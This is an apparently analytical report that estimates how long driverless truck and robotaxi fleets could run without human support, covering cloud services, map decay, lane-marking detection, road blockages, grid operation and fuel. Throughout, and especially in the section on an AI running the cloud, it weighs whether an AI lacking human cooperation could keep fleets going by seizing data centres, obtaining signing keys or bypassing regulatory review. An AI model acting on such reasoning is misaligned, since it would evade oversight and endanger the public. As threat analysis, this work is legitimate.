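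However, the standard is meant to protect other road users, so a fleet would probably meet it even if all its trucks pulled into lay-bys and stopped delivering when they lost their link.

Other Chinese rules assume that people and networks stay available. Shanghai's new measures for test and demonstration vehicles require the operator to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. They also require one remote safety officer per car by default, though the operator can get approval for one officer to cover up to three cars, according to the running list *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Gasgoo's *Filling Industry Gap, Two 5G Autonomous Driving Network Standards Take Effect* (2026) reported that the industry ministry approved two network standards for highly automated driving in June. Better networks make lost connections rarer, but they also give companies less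 reason to build cars that can operate without a connection.

### What the cars get from outside

A robotaxi company typically runs its cars from a central cloud, with shared systems for routing, navigation and remote assistance, as Tech Brew explained after Wuhan. The cloud does other jobs too, and losing some of them would affect a fleet much sooner than losing others. The times below are estimates based on how such systems generally work, because operators publish hardly any figures.

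| Outside function | If it stops | Rough time before it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Regular contact with the operator | The car pulls over, or stops where it is, if its rules require a live link | Seconds to minutes |
| Dispatch | The car finishes its trip and has no next job | Minutes for taxis, hours for long-distance trucks |
| Routing | A car that plans its own routes carries on without traffic news; one that needs a server is stuck at the first unplanned detour | Minutes, or never |
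| Log upload | Onboard storage fills up, and new records overwrite old ones | Hours to days, with little effect on driving |
| Login and security keys | The car can no longer prove its identity, so it loses the other services | Days to a year or more; at once if somebody cancels its access |
| Map delivery | The stored map drifts away from the road | Months |
| Software updates and retraining | Known faults stay, and the system stops adapting | Months to years |

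The first row seems to be the one that mattered in Wuhan, and it is mostly a matter of policy. A car normally steers without a distant server, because the round trip would be too slow and unreliable. Companies require a live link so they can reach a car that gets into trouble. The maker therefore chooses how long a car may drive without contact and what it does when that time runs out. Waymo's cars look for a suitable place to pull over, while Baidu's, if the press account is right, stopped on the spot. An engineer could change either rule in software, but if a truck were allowed to drive for a day without contact, nobody could call it back during that day.

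When dispatch fails, fleets with shorter trips go idle sooner. If every trip takes *D* minutes and the vehicles are evenly spread through their trips at the time of the failure, the share still on a trip after *t* minutes is 1 − *t*/*D*. With 20-minute taxi rides, half the fleet is idle after ten minutes and all of it after twenty. With ten-hour truck journeys, half the trucks are still working after five hours. Trucks that run between the same two depots could also easily carry a month of scheduled runs in a small file, which taxis can't do because nobody knows a day ahead who their passengers will be.

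Log upload matters least for driving. A vehicle that records a gigabyte of sensor data every second would fill a 20-terabyte drive in about five and a half hours, but it can record over the oldest data. China, however, requires automated vehicles to carry a system that stores driving data, and a maker might reasonably program a car not to set off with a broken recorder.

The least visible dependence is on digital certificates, the signed files with an expiry date that a car and a server usually use to identify each other. New certificates for public websites currently last at most 200 days, but a fleet operator can give its own cars longer ones, so expiry could come next week or in ten years. Certificates issued in the same batch may all expire on the same day. If a server then rejects a car's connection, the loss looks just like a network failure.

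Waymo's filings describe what its cars do at dark signals and when they lose contact with remote staff, but not how many minutes pass before a car stops operating, how long its credentials last, or how old its map can be before it won't drive. Baidu has disclosed even less. These omissions are understandable, since some of these details would help someone stop the cars deliberately. But outsiders therefore can't tell whether a fleet would keep running for a minute or a month without its cloud services.

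### Large cloud outages

There seems to be no public report that either of two big commercial cloud outages in 2025 stranded a driverless fleet. Google's cloud failed for several hours in June, and on 20 October a fault at Amazon Web Services in northern Virginia disrupted apps and websites around the world for much of the day. If driverless cars depended heavily on general cloud services, these outages should have stopped some of them.

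This is weak evidence that the cars are robust. Their operators may use other data centres or run critical services separately, and few people would notice a fleet that couldn't take bookings for an hour when many other apps were also down. But it does suggest that losing a large cloud provider doesn't necessarily strand cars in traffic.

According to Amazon, its cloud failure happened when two automated processes interfered with each other and left an empty record in the system computers use to find a key database. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to correct it by hand. An unattended cloud could presumably run for a long time before hitting a fault like this, with nobody there to fix it.

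But the cloud could fail less often if everyone stopped work. Google's engineers estimated in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) that roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system, and most of those outages would never happen if no one released new code or settings. If 70% of failures disappeared, the imaginary cloud that fails every six months would fail every twenty months, and half of the fleets that depend on it would last more than a year. This assumes the power stays on and enough servers keep working.

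### How a stored map ages

To make an HD map, a company drives the streets with survey vehicles carrying laser scanners, cameras and precise positioning equipment. Software aligns the overlapping scans into one three-dimensional model and picks out lane lines, kerbs, signs and signals. People then check the result and add what a scan can't show, such as which signal governs which lane. A car can often locate itself to within centimetres by matching live sensor data to this model. A mismatch in one place may mean the road has changed, while a mismatch everywhere probably means the car has misjudged its position.

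A mismatch between the map and what one car detects is weak evidence that the road has changed, because a parked lorry can hide a lane line. If several cars report the same mismatch, a real change is more likely, and the company can redraw that piece of map, check it and send it to the fleet.

In *Trust, but Verify* (2021), John Lambert and James Hays published the first dataset for detecting where a map no longer matches the road. They searched for such changes in thousands of hours of driving, recorded over more than nine months in six North American cities. Real changes were so rare that they trained their detectors mainly on maps they had deliberately altered, and the detectors could still recognise real changes. The work is five years old, and because they were looking specifically for changes, their count can't be used to estimate how quickly maps go out of date. Public figures for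 that rate are hard to find, although every operator with a map must have its own.

Without a measured rate of road changes, one can still calculate how quickly a frozen map would go out of date at an assumed rate. If each kilometre of road undergoes *c* relevant changes a year, the chance that a route of *L* kilometres still matches its map after *t* years is *e*^(−*cLt*). At a hypothetical rate of one change per 100 km each month (*c* = 0.12), a 500 km truck route would undergo an average of five changes in the first month, and the chance that a frozen map still matched the whole route would be under 1%.

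A vehicle can often adjust to a road that differs from its map, so the number of road changes overstates the problem. If the onboard system can handle 999 changes in 1,000, the same route, with 60 changes in a year, has only about a 6% chance of including one it can't handle. If the system can handle only 95 in 100, the chance is 95%. How long a stored map stays usable therefore depends far more on how well the vehicle handles a wrong map than on how often roads change.

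A map can also fail suddenly. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily. Because a company can update every car's map overnight, one bad update can affect the whole fleet. A fleet that no longer received map updates would not face this risk.

Some researchers want cars to replace the stored map with a local one drawn from their sensors as they drive. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), Adam Lilja and colleagues found that published results overstated how well this method works. Over 80% of the validation and test samples in one of the two standard datasets, and 40% in the other, came from within five metres of a place in the training data, so that many systems had in effect memorised the streets. When Lilja's team separated the training and test areas properly, some scores fell by more than 45 points on a scale of 100.

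The finding is discouraging for fleets that must drive in new places, but less so for fleets that repeat the same routes. A network that has memorised a highway stores a kind of map in its parameters. Like any other map, that map goes out of date, and correcting it means retraining the network.

If people were gone, road layouts would mostly stop changing, because nobody would move lanes, build roundabouts or set out cones. The roads would decay, but a stored map might become more useful for a while, since it would still show where the lanes had been after the paint wore away. If people were still around but refused to support the fleet, they would keep rebuilding roads for themselves, and the map would go out of date at its usual rate.

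### Retraining, and what happens without it

Companies improve driving software in a repeating cycle. Cars record situations they handled badly, and engineers pick out the useful ones. People or other software label what each scene contains. The company then trains a new version, tests it in simulated traffic, on closed tracks and on public roads, and releases it to part of the fleet before the rest.

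Machines are taking over some of these steps. Lucia (2026), in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*, reported that Baidu unveiled Apollo World on 3 November 2026. Apollo World is a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how a scene will develop. AI agents control the other road users, so a car can be trained in traffic that reacts to it. About 100 robotaxis were already driving on the new architecture, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *Baidu stellt Weltmodell Apollo World vor*. Such a simulator reduces the need for road tests and perhaps for labelling. But it can't detect changes to real roads that nobody has added to it, so a person or a machine still has to compare it with new recordings.

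People have more control over approval. The new Chinese standard requires manufacturers to run simulations, track tests and road tests, and separate testing bodies then confirm the results. A draft of the revised traffic law would forbid anyone to change the automated driving function without authorisation, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Losing these reviewers wouldn't stop any cars. An AI that ignored the law could skip their review, but it would lose an independent check on whether the new version was worse than the old one.

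No public study seems to have frozen a driverless fleet's software and measured how its performance declined over the following years. The experiment would be expensive, and no company wants to run old software on public roads to see what goes wrong. One can instead extend the earlier model, in which a vehicle gets stuck for good on average once every *H* hours of driving. Suppose *H* starts at 10,000 hours and each vehicle drives 5,000 hours a year. If *H* stays constant, 61% of the vehicles are still moving after one year and 37% after two. If changes in the world halve *H* every year, 49% are still moving after one year and 11% after two. After the first month, the two cases differ by about a tenth of a percentage point.

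So even fairly rapid decline would hardly matter in an emergency lasting weeks, but over several years it could determine whether any fleet is left. The halving is an invented number, and the true rate surely differs between places. Conditions on a fixed highway route change slowly, while on city streets new kinds of vehicles keep appearing and people's behavior keeps changing, including how they act around robotaxis once they learn that the cars always give way. The Chinese standard includes electric bicycles in its test scenarios because they are so common there, and a system built for streets without them would need a lot of retraining.

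If people disappeared, driving conditions would change abruptly at first and then more slowly. On the first day there would be no pedestrians, oncoming traffic or roadworks crews, which would remove much of what makes driving hard. But there might also be thousands of abandoned vehicles in the lanes, many of them crashed, and before long animals and fallen branches that nobody clears. The training data contain few scenes like that. A driving system that was no longer updated might do badly in the first week and then get no worse for some time. If it couldn't pass an abandoned bus on Monday, it still couldn't pass it on Friday unless somebody had retrained it.

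### A cloud that an AI runs

If people operate the cloud, the effect of losing their help depends on whether they act against the fleet or simply vanish. Staff who stay at work but refuse to help can shut the fleet down without waiting for a fault. They can cancel its keys, or send one command to pull over, as Waymo did for good reasons on the night of the blackout. The cars would be off the road within minutes. If the staff vanished instead, the fleet would keep its dispatch and its keys until the first fault that needed a person.

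However, an AI that had lost human cooperation would need data centres to run itself. If it had secured those, the fleet's cloud would be a small addition. Dispatch, routing, map correction, key renewal and much of retraining are software work, the kind AI systems are already best at. The sceptic's third premise, that an AI couldn't replace the missing services in time, therefore looks weak for these services. It is stronger for the hardware they run on, because people or machines have to replace dead disks and keep the power on.

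An AI that controlled the servers might still not control the cars, because a well-designed car accepts new software only if it carries a signature made with the manufacturer's secret key. An AI that already operated the fleet might hold that key, but the cars would reject updates from one that had seized the data centre without it. That AI would have to find the key, find a flaw in the cars' security, or reach each car's computer physically, which usually means getting a person or a capable robot to the depot.

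## Tests of machine perception on worn and blocked roads

An AI that ran its own cloud and held the vehicles' keys would still need roads that its trucks could detect and get through. Road crews repaint lines, replace signs, fill potholes, plough snow and clear wrecks. Researchers have studied faded lines in much more detail than the other problems these crews fix, but a blocked road would probably stop a fleet sooner. A flood or a fallen tree can close a route in the first week without them, while faded lines seem to cause trouble mainly on wet nights, after a couple of years.

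### Brightness, contrast and width

Road markings contain glass beads that reflect headlights back towards the driver. Engineers call this retroreflectivity and measure it in millicandelas per square metre per lux (mcd for short). A new white line might start at around 300 mcd. The current US manual on road signs and markings requires at least 50 mcd in dry conditions where the speed limit is 35 mph or more.

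A camera finds a line by its contrast with the road. Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025), in *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, drove a test car along nine 100-metre stretches of German motorway. To the camera, flat white lines looked about six times as bright as the road on dry nights, but only about twice as bright in light rain at night. Lines with a raised texture, which lets water drain off, stayed about five times as bright. *Effects of the Wet Retroreflectivity and Luminance of Pavement Markings* (2019) explained that a film of water dims a line by bending the light so that most of it no longer returns to the car.

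Contrast is only a proxy, since it doesn't tell us whether a working system would have found the line. For actual detection rates, the clearest experiment is a slightly older one from a Korean test track, *Optimizing Lane Departure Warning System Towards AI-Centered Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The researchers wore lines down with a grinder, then drove over them at 60 km/h in a car with a lane departure warning system, ten times per condition. By day the system recognised every line, even in artificial rain. At night its results for white lines depended on both wear and weather:

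| Brightness of white line | Night, no rain | Night, 20 mm of rain an hour | Night, 40 mm an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 253 mcd | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 142 mcd | 90% | 70% | Under 50% |
| 104 mcd | 90% | 50% | Under 30% |

Detection of yellow lines at 76 mcd and blue lines at 60 mcd also fell to 50% at night in the lighter rain. The pattern is convincing, but ten runs are too few to give precise rates. A system that missed one line in ten would get a perfect score over ten runs about a third of the time.

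Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, tested open-source driving software on an Austrian test track. The software found flat lines with a probability of 87% on a dry night but only 71% in heavy daytime rain, where the Korean system had made no mistakes. With rain and a glaring lamp at dusk, the probability was 53% for flat lines and 39% for textured ones. The team could not find a minimum contrast above which the software was reliable, because the software also used edges and other features of the road. Two of the four authors work for a maker of marking materials, as does one of Biermeier's co-authors, which is a reason for some caution about their preference for textured lines.

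Line width seems to matter less than brightness. Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, compared 4-inch and 6-inch lines in Texas and Minnesota. On open roads in Minnesota, a commercial camera system's confidence was slightly higher on the wider lines, but the difference was not statistically significant. The camera could follow brighter lines further ahead. But the team found no badly worn 6-inch lines to test, so extra width might still help once the paint has faded.

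A lane line can also be missing for a stretch. In *Research on Reliability of Vehicle Line Detection and Lane Keeping Systems* (2025), Lithuanian researchers simulated a car on a bend at 60 km/h. The car stayed on the road through a 19.5-metre gap in the line but left it when the gap was 20.7 metres. The exact limit is specific to their model. On real bends with damaged lines, wet tarmac and snow at the roadside, three production cars lost the lane in one or two of every four runs.

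### Do the results hold on public roads?

Shaon, Orlova and Jackson (2024), in *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut*, found no apparent relationship between a line's brightness, width, colour or contrast and whether cars detected it. They used video from production cars that Consumer Reports drove on public roads before and after repainting. The cars tended to detect lines of 50 to 100 mcd, and reliably detected lines just 3 inches wide. Poor video and location errors limited the comparison to five of the eight cars.

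The Connecticut team judged detection by what the car displayed on its dashboard, and a newer study gives reason to doubt that measure. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed 39,800 seconds of difficult real-world driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers. They compared each car's display with a separate camera system facing the same road. The display showed a problem in only an estimated 47% of the seconds when the lines were hard to see. In half of the episodes in which the separate system had low confidence, the display never showed a problem.

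Results on faded paint also varied by make. Hyundai's display showed "not detected" in 23% of seconds on faded lines and 14% on clear ones, and Honda's did so in 9% and 5%. Toyota's showed it less often on faded lines (21%) than on clear ones (31%). The separate system had low confidence in 13% of seconds on faded lines and 8% on clear ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Yang and colleagues adjusted for speed, lighting and other conditions. So fading probably hurts detection on ordinary roads, but by less than the track tests might suggest, and the make of car matters a lot.

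### From driver assistance to driverless vehicles

For practical reasons, all these detection tests used driver-assistance systems, which warn a driver or adjust the steering slightly. Lane keeping assistance came with 86% of model year 2023 vehicles in the United States, so researchers can rent a suitable car, and road agencies will pay for the tests because they must decide how much paint to buy. Waymo owns all of its robotaxis, so outsiders can't easily run them repeatedly over a ground-down line and record what the software detects.

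A driver-assistance camera may have little except the painted line to locate the lane. A driverless car can also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to find its position on its HD map from kerbs, walls, poles and barriers. If the paint fades, the car loses one of several clues to its position. Radar can't detect paint, but it can detect barriers and other vehicles in rain. The tests above therefore probably overstate the harm from worn lines for such a car. They apply more directly to a vehicle that relies on cameras and has no detailed map.

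Lidar is a poor substitute for the camera in reading painted lines, though. In the German motorway test, the average lidar contrast of flat lines fell from 3.19 on a dry night to 0.67 on a wet one, and that of textured lines from 2.00 to 0.79. Even when dry, two dull flat lines of about 40 mcd returned less than 20% more laser light than the road, although they were still about three times as bright as the road in the camera image. Biermeier and colleagues tested only straight road and light rain. Research on finding lanes by lidar is also fairly new. *Pandar128 dataset for lane line detection* (2025) counted only three earlier benchmark datasets for lane detection, one of them recorded with lidar.

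Highways have fewer landmarks than city streets, but a truck can measure its distance from the edge using a long guard rail and estimate how far along the road it is using satellite positioning. The hard stretches would be those with no rail, kerb or visible paint. Snow can create such a stretch in an hour by covering the lines and obscuring the shape of the verge.

There is much less evidence on signs. The European Commission's *Study on common specifications for road markings and road signs* reviewed research on how both affect human drivers and assistance systems, but there seem to be no published detection rates for driverless vehicles facing naturally faded, dirty or overgrown signs. A stored map should make up for most permanent signs, including those for stops, speed limits and low bridges. A truck would need to know about low bridges even if nobody else were on the road. A map can't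 replace a newly placed temporary sign, and Waymo's recalls over roadworks suggest that its cars did not always act on temporary signs, even when the signs were presumably new and clean.

### How quickly the road decays

The following lifetimes are engineering rules of thumb for roads in normal use. They vary widely with traffic, climate and materials.

| Part of the road | Usual measure | Rough life | Effect of frost and snow |
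|---|---|---|---|
| Painted line | Retroreflectivity | 1 to 3 years | Ploughs scrape it off |
| Thermoplastic line, melted onto the road | Retroreflectivity | 3 to 8 years | Ploughs chip and shave it |
| Sign face | Retroreflectivity and colour | 10 to 15 years or more | Snow hides it; sunlight does most of the lasting damage |
| Asphalt surface | Roughness, cracking and depth of ruts | 10 to 20 years before resurfacing | Water freezes in cracks and opens potholes, sometimes within one winter |

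To see when a line would cross one of the Korean thresholds, suppose a new white line starts at 300 mcd and loses the same proportion of its brightness every year. Roads & Bridges' *Wet Retroreflective Pavement Markings Can Help Prevent Crashes* gives a specification that can supply a rate: 200 mcd when new and at least 50 mcd over a four-year life. A fall from 200 to 50 in four years means that brightness halves every two years. That specification is for wet lines, so applying its rate to the 300 mcd line is a guess. After *t* years, the line's brightness is then

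300 × 2^(−*t*/2) mcd.

After about six months, the markings' retroreflectivity falls below 253 mcd, a level at which the Korean system still recognised everything. It falls to 142 mcd after 2.2 years and 104 mcd after 3.1 years, and takes more than five years to reach the US minimum of 50 mcd.

At 2.2 years, the tested system would miss about three in ten lines at night in heavy rain, but it missed only about one in ten on a night without rain and none by day. Few places have more than a few dozen hours a year of rain that heavy at night, and a truck that depended on painted lines could park until the rain stopped, with little effect on deliveries. Worn paint would therefore limit the conditions in which the fleet could operate well before it stopped the fleet altogether.

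The line would also last longer if people were gone, because tyres do much of the damage. Suppose weather causes a quarter of the wear and traffic the rest, and traffic falls by 90%. The line would then wear at about a third of its former rate and take 6.6 years to reach 142 mcd. Without ploughs scraping it, the line might last even longer, although snow would cover it until the thaw.

Pavement is more sensitive to the kind of traffic that remains. By a common rule of thumb, the damage from an axle rises with about the fourth power of its load, so a ten-tonne truck axle does roughly 10,000 times as much damage as a one-tonne car axle. Removing most of the trucks from a highway would therefore protect the surface far more than removing all the cars. A small fleet carrying chips and spare parts might wear out the road quite slowly, and frost and tree roots might do more damage than its vehicles.

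### Floods, roadworks and wrecks

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a notice that Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The car would have passed a test that measured only detection, because the mistake was in how its software responded to the water.

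Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driving systems. It first used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This sensible precaution relies on outside weather information instead of the car's own detection of flooding. In May the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026).

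The November storms in San Francisco were a partial test of how this worked in practice. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) notes that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection at Oak and Cole Streets, and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard before the company paused service at around 11 am.

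Roadworks have caused at least as much trouble. In May Waymo took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami because of 13 incidents in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into closed construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Waymo then recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis in June, according to Dent (2026) in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

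Waymo's freeway rides began to return in Phoenix on 29 July (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). But on 17 November, California regulators barred the fleet from the state's freeways after a series of safety incidents (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026). Within days, Waymo issued further recalls over cars entering closed freeway lanes (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026).

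If everyone were gone, a truck that ignored an old closure sign might often get through, because no workers would be in its way. But floods would probably get worse, because nobody would clear the drains or issue local warnings.

Performance in snow is harder to judge from the service record, because Waymo's operational design domain in California excludes widespread snow and ice. A company that follows such a rule parks its cars in those conditions, so its record doesn't show how well they would drive. Without ploughs, the fleet would have to wait for a thaw, which might take from a day to four months depending on the place.

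A fallen tree, a rockslide or a burnt-out lorry is a different kind of problem, because perfect perception doesn't remove it. A vehicle can steer round an object if part of the road is free. If not, it has to find another route or wait for something to move the obstacle. Suppose total blockages occur at random, once a month for every 1,000 km of road, and a truck needs a 500 km route. That is an average of one new blockage every two months. The chance of finding the route open then depends on how fast somebody clears it:

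| Who clears the road | Chance that the route is open |
|---|---|
| Crews, within five hours | 99.7% |
| A slow machine, within a week | 89% |
| Nobody, after one month | 61% |
| Nobody, after six months | 5% |

The blockage rate is invented, and a wide highway is surely blocked less often than a forest road. Alternative routes also help. With three separate routes of the same length, the chance that at least one is open is 94% after a month but only 14% after six months. Even at a tenth of the assumed rate, a single route has only about a 55% chance of being open after a year. Unless blockages are much rarer than this, they would close the route before its paint became too faint to use.

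The second row of the table is the encouraging one for an AI. The AI would need only a machine that could reach a wreck within a week and drag it aside, which is far less than today's emergency service provides. Without such a machine, trucks that broke down on the road would add to the blockages. Vehicles built for rough ground could get around some blockages, and armies have tried using such vehicles to carry supplies.

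The worst period might be at the start. If people disappeared suddenly, their abandoned vehicles could close a highway near a city within minutes, though if people stopped work in a more orderly way, most would park first.

### Roads as they are

Officials and developers describe the dependence on road upkeep differently. The latest US manual, published in December 2023, has a part on automated vehicles that recommends road agencies consider measures such as high-contrast markings on pale road surfaces. Its 2020 draft would have required 6-inch lines on all roads with speed limits above 40 mph. According to Pike and colleagues, the Federal Highway Administration dropped the requirement after agencies objected to the cost and some warned that they might stop marking certain minor roads. *Recommendations for Road Markings to Improve Machine Vision in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that lines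 designed for human eyes may not work for cameras in low light and bad weather.

Developers tend to say that their systems can handle roads as they are, and Waymo says this about closures missing from its maps. The freeway recalls show that this was not always true, but its cars also drive every day on streets whose markings nobody has upgraded for them. Road agencies also want systems that can do this. Shaon and colleagues report that Connecticut's transport department would not welcome technologies that work only if agencies can "maintain pristine roads".

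Both sides can be right, because they are making different claims. Better road markings can make a camera more reliable without being essential to a car that has a map and lidar. "Roads as they are" also means roads that crews still maintain. A system that copes with today's potholes and faded lines can handle the normal backlog of repairs, but that doesn't show it could handle roads left unrepaired for ten years.

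On a neglected road, faults would occur together and worsen each other. Leaves block a drain, water collects on the carriageway, and the puddle hides both the lane line and a pothole. In winter the water freezes in the cracks and enlarges the hole. If hidden lines, standing water and potholes each independently stopped one truck in 100 on a route, together they would stop about three in 100. But a truck that could have steered round the pothole may not detect it under the water, so the real figure could be a good deal higher. A flood might also wash out a culvert, the pipe that carries a stream under the road, and take the road with it. Tests of paint or cameras don't show how often that would happen.

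Researchers could learn something about this fairly cheaply by running a driverless truck, with a safety driver on board, on roads left unmaintained for years. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

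## Electricity and fuel: supply calculations and breakdown records

Even a truck that can handle damaged or blocked roads must recharge or refuel every day or two. Electricity and diesel have separate supply chains, and people work at every stage of both. The times to failure below are rough estimates, and each assumes that only the people at that stage leave.

| Stage | What people do there | Time to failure |
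|---|---|---|
| **Electricity:** power plant | Answer alarms, supply fuel, repair breakdowns | Hours to weeks |
| Grid control | Balance supply and demand, hold the voltage, switch lines | Seconds to hours once something goes wrong |
| Power lines | Clear trees, replace fuses and transformers | Months |
| Depot | Maintain chargers and cables | Weeks to years, one charger at a time |
| Plug | Connect and disconnect the cable | Under a day or two |
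| **Diesel:** well and refinery | Run and repair the plant | Weeks, while stocks last |
| Terminal and tanker | Load the fuel, drive it, connect the hose | Days to weeks, while the depot's tank lasts |
| Pump | Put the nozzle in the truck | Two to four days |

### A grid without operators

A grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. If the plants produce too little, their generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. Plants then disconnect to protect their equipment, which makes the shortage worse. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) reports that during the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, against a normal 60, before operators could cut off enough customers. The operators stopped the fall, but millions of people lost power.

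There seems to be no record of a large grid running without its operators. The most detailed estimate comes from Una, in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a newspaper-column answer by an engineer who had spent many months in power plant control rooms. The estimate for North America goes plant by plant:

| Type of plant | Likely time unattended | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
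| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | A critical alarm every one to three hours; bunkers that hold 8 to 24 hours of coal |
| Combined-cycle gas | A day or two | Many controls; pipelines that hold their pressure for one to three days |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Any event that requires an operator's response; the fuel itself lasts about 500 days |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure; the water often lasts weeks or months |

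The grid would fail sooner than its best plants would on their own, because the plants share a network. Una guessed that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24. With some warning, operators could keep some power on much longer by splitting the grid into islands and cutting off most customers. Nuclear plants might then run for a year or more, and coal plants could stretch their stockpiles to six months.

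This is one engineer's old guess. Coal supplied about 51% of US electricity in Una's figures and supplies far less now. An unattended grid should last longer with fewer coal plants, but gas has replaced much of the coal, and gas plants need pipelines that somebody has to keep pressurised.

Breakdown records allow a partial check. Unplanned outages took out the equivalent of 9.2% of North America's conventional generation in 2025, according to figures from NERC, the continent's grid reliability body, reported by Utility Dive. If an average repair takes three days, an invented figure, each plant would break down about once a month. Without repairs, the grid would lose 15% of its capacity, roughly a normal reserve, in five days, and half of it in three weeks. So breakdowns alone would probably leave the grid running for days. Una's 24 hours depends more on unanswered alarms and empty coal bunkers.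 An AI running the control rooms could answer many of the alarms, but it would still need a machine to push the coal.

Operators can also be too slow to help. At 12:32:57 on 28 April 2025, a loss of generation around Granada set off a chain of disconnections, and 24 seconds later Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from a panel set up by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, attributes the blackout to excessive voltage. Spain's operators had devices called shunt reactors that lower the voltage, but they switched these by hand. About 58% of that capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The operators had also just calmed oscillations in the grid, but the steps they took raised the voltage.

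The panel wants automation to replace such manual steps, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. That supports the case for AI, since software could have switched the reactors in time. But automation copes best with failures its designers anticipated. Spain and Portugal already had automatic defences, which disconnected customers as designed but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

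A grid that had lost all its customers might be prone to the same kind of failure, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* (Wormuth, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Ontario's demand fell by about 10% during its strictest COVID-19 lockdown, and operators had to cut generation sharply to match. Canada had no major disruptions, but operators were still running its grid.

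### Starting again from nothing

Most power plants need electricity to start. After a total grid collapse, operators therefore begin with a few "black-start" plants, often hydroelectric ones or gas turbines, that can start by themselves. Each sends power along a planned route to a larger plant. Operators then reconnect customers in small blocks, so that demand never exceeds supply, and build up a separate section of working grid, called an island. Finally, they match the frequencies of neighbouring islands and join them. NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* requires American grid companies to plan these steps, including the first switching on each route.

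Spain had eight such islands working by 15:30, three hours after the collapse, though some first attempts failed and some lines tripped repeatedly. Portugal's transmission grid was back at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00. Gas and hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco were crucial to the restart, according to *Blackout and system restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025). If a whole continent lost power, it would have no neighbouring grids like these to help it restart.

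The best evidence on how much of this work needs people on site comes from FERC (2017), a study by staff of the US energy regulator, who asked eight grid organisations how they would restart the grid after losing their remote monitoring and control systems. All eight said they could still do it, but it would take longer and they would have to send more people to substations to throw switches and report voltages by phone. Even when remote control works, they send crews to substations along the restart routes, and specially trained staff connect the separately restarted sections of the grid.

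An AI without human cooperation would face the opposite problem, with working remote controls but no crews. Nobody seems to have tested a restart under those conditions. The AI would also be short of time. FERC found that substation batteries, which the remote controls also depend on, typically last at least eight hours, but the eight organisations expected a full restart to take more than a day. Some have permanent generators at key substations, and several can bring in portable ones, but people have to haul and refuel the portable ones. If the batteries at a substation run down before the AI has re-energised it, the AI may lose the ability to switch anything there.

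A grid controlled by good software might run for days without field crews, but it might never restart after its first total collapse.

### Faults on the line

Some power line faults clear on their own. If a branch touches a wire and falls off, a device called a recloser switches the power back on. Hackaday's *When The Grid Goes Dark* (2017) explains that permanent faults need technicians and that a fuse works only once.

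The average customer in New England lost power 0.951 times in 2024, excluding major events such as big storms, and each interruption lasted about two hours, according to the US Energy Information Administration's table *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State*. Including major events, the average was 1.382 interruptions.

These figures give a rough time to failure for one depot's connection if the rest of the grid stays up. If interruptions occur at random and nobody makes repairs, the chance that the depot still has power after *t* years is *e*^(−0.951*t*), or *e*^(−1.382*t*) with major events included. The second formula gives 89% after a month, 50% after six months and 25% after a year. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because a control room can restore some customers by remote switching, and a depot beside a substation has less line that could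 fail.

Without repair crews, outages that now last a few hours would continue indefinitely. American customers went without power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, and major weather events caused about 80% of that time, according to T&D World's *U.S. Power Outages Nearly Double in 2024, Driven by Major Weather Events* (2025). The EIA reported that Hurricane Helene alone cut off 5.9 million customers in ten states.

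Crews that kept the grid running for their own use would also repair the lines they share with the depot, but they could disconnect the depot by opening one switch.

### Thirteen days of diesel

Diesel is easy to store, so a fleet that burns it can go longer without its suppliers. A full 10,000-gallon depot tank would fuel 65,000 miles of driving at 6.5 miles per gallon, a typical figure for a loaded highway truck. Ten trucks driving 500 miles a day would empty the tank in 13 days and would need 28 such tanks to run for a year.

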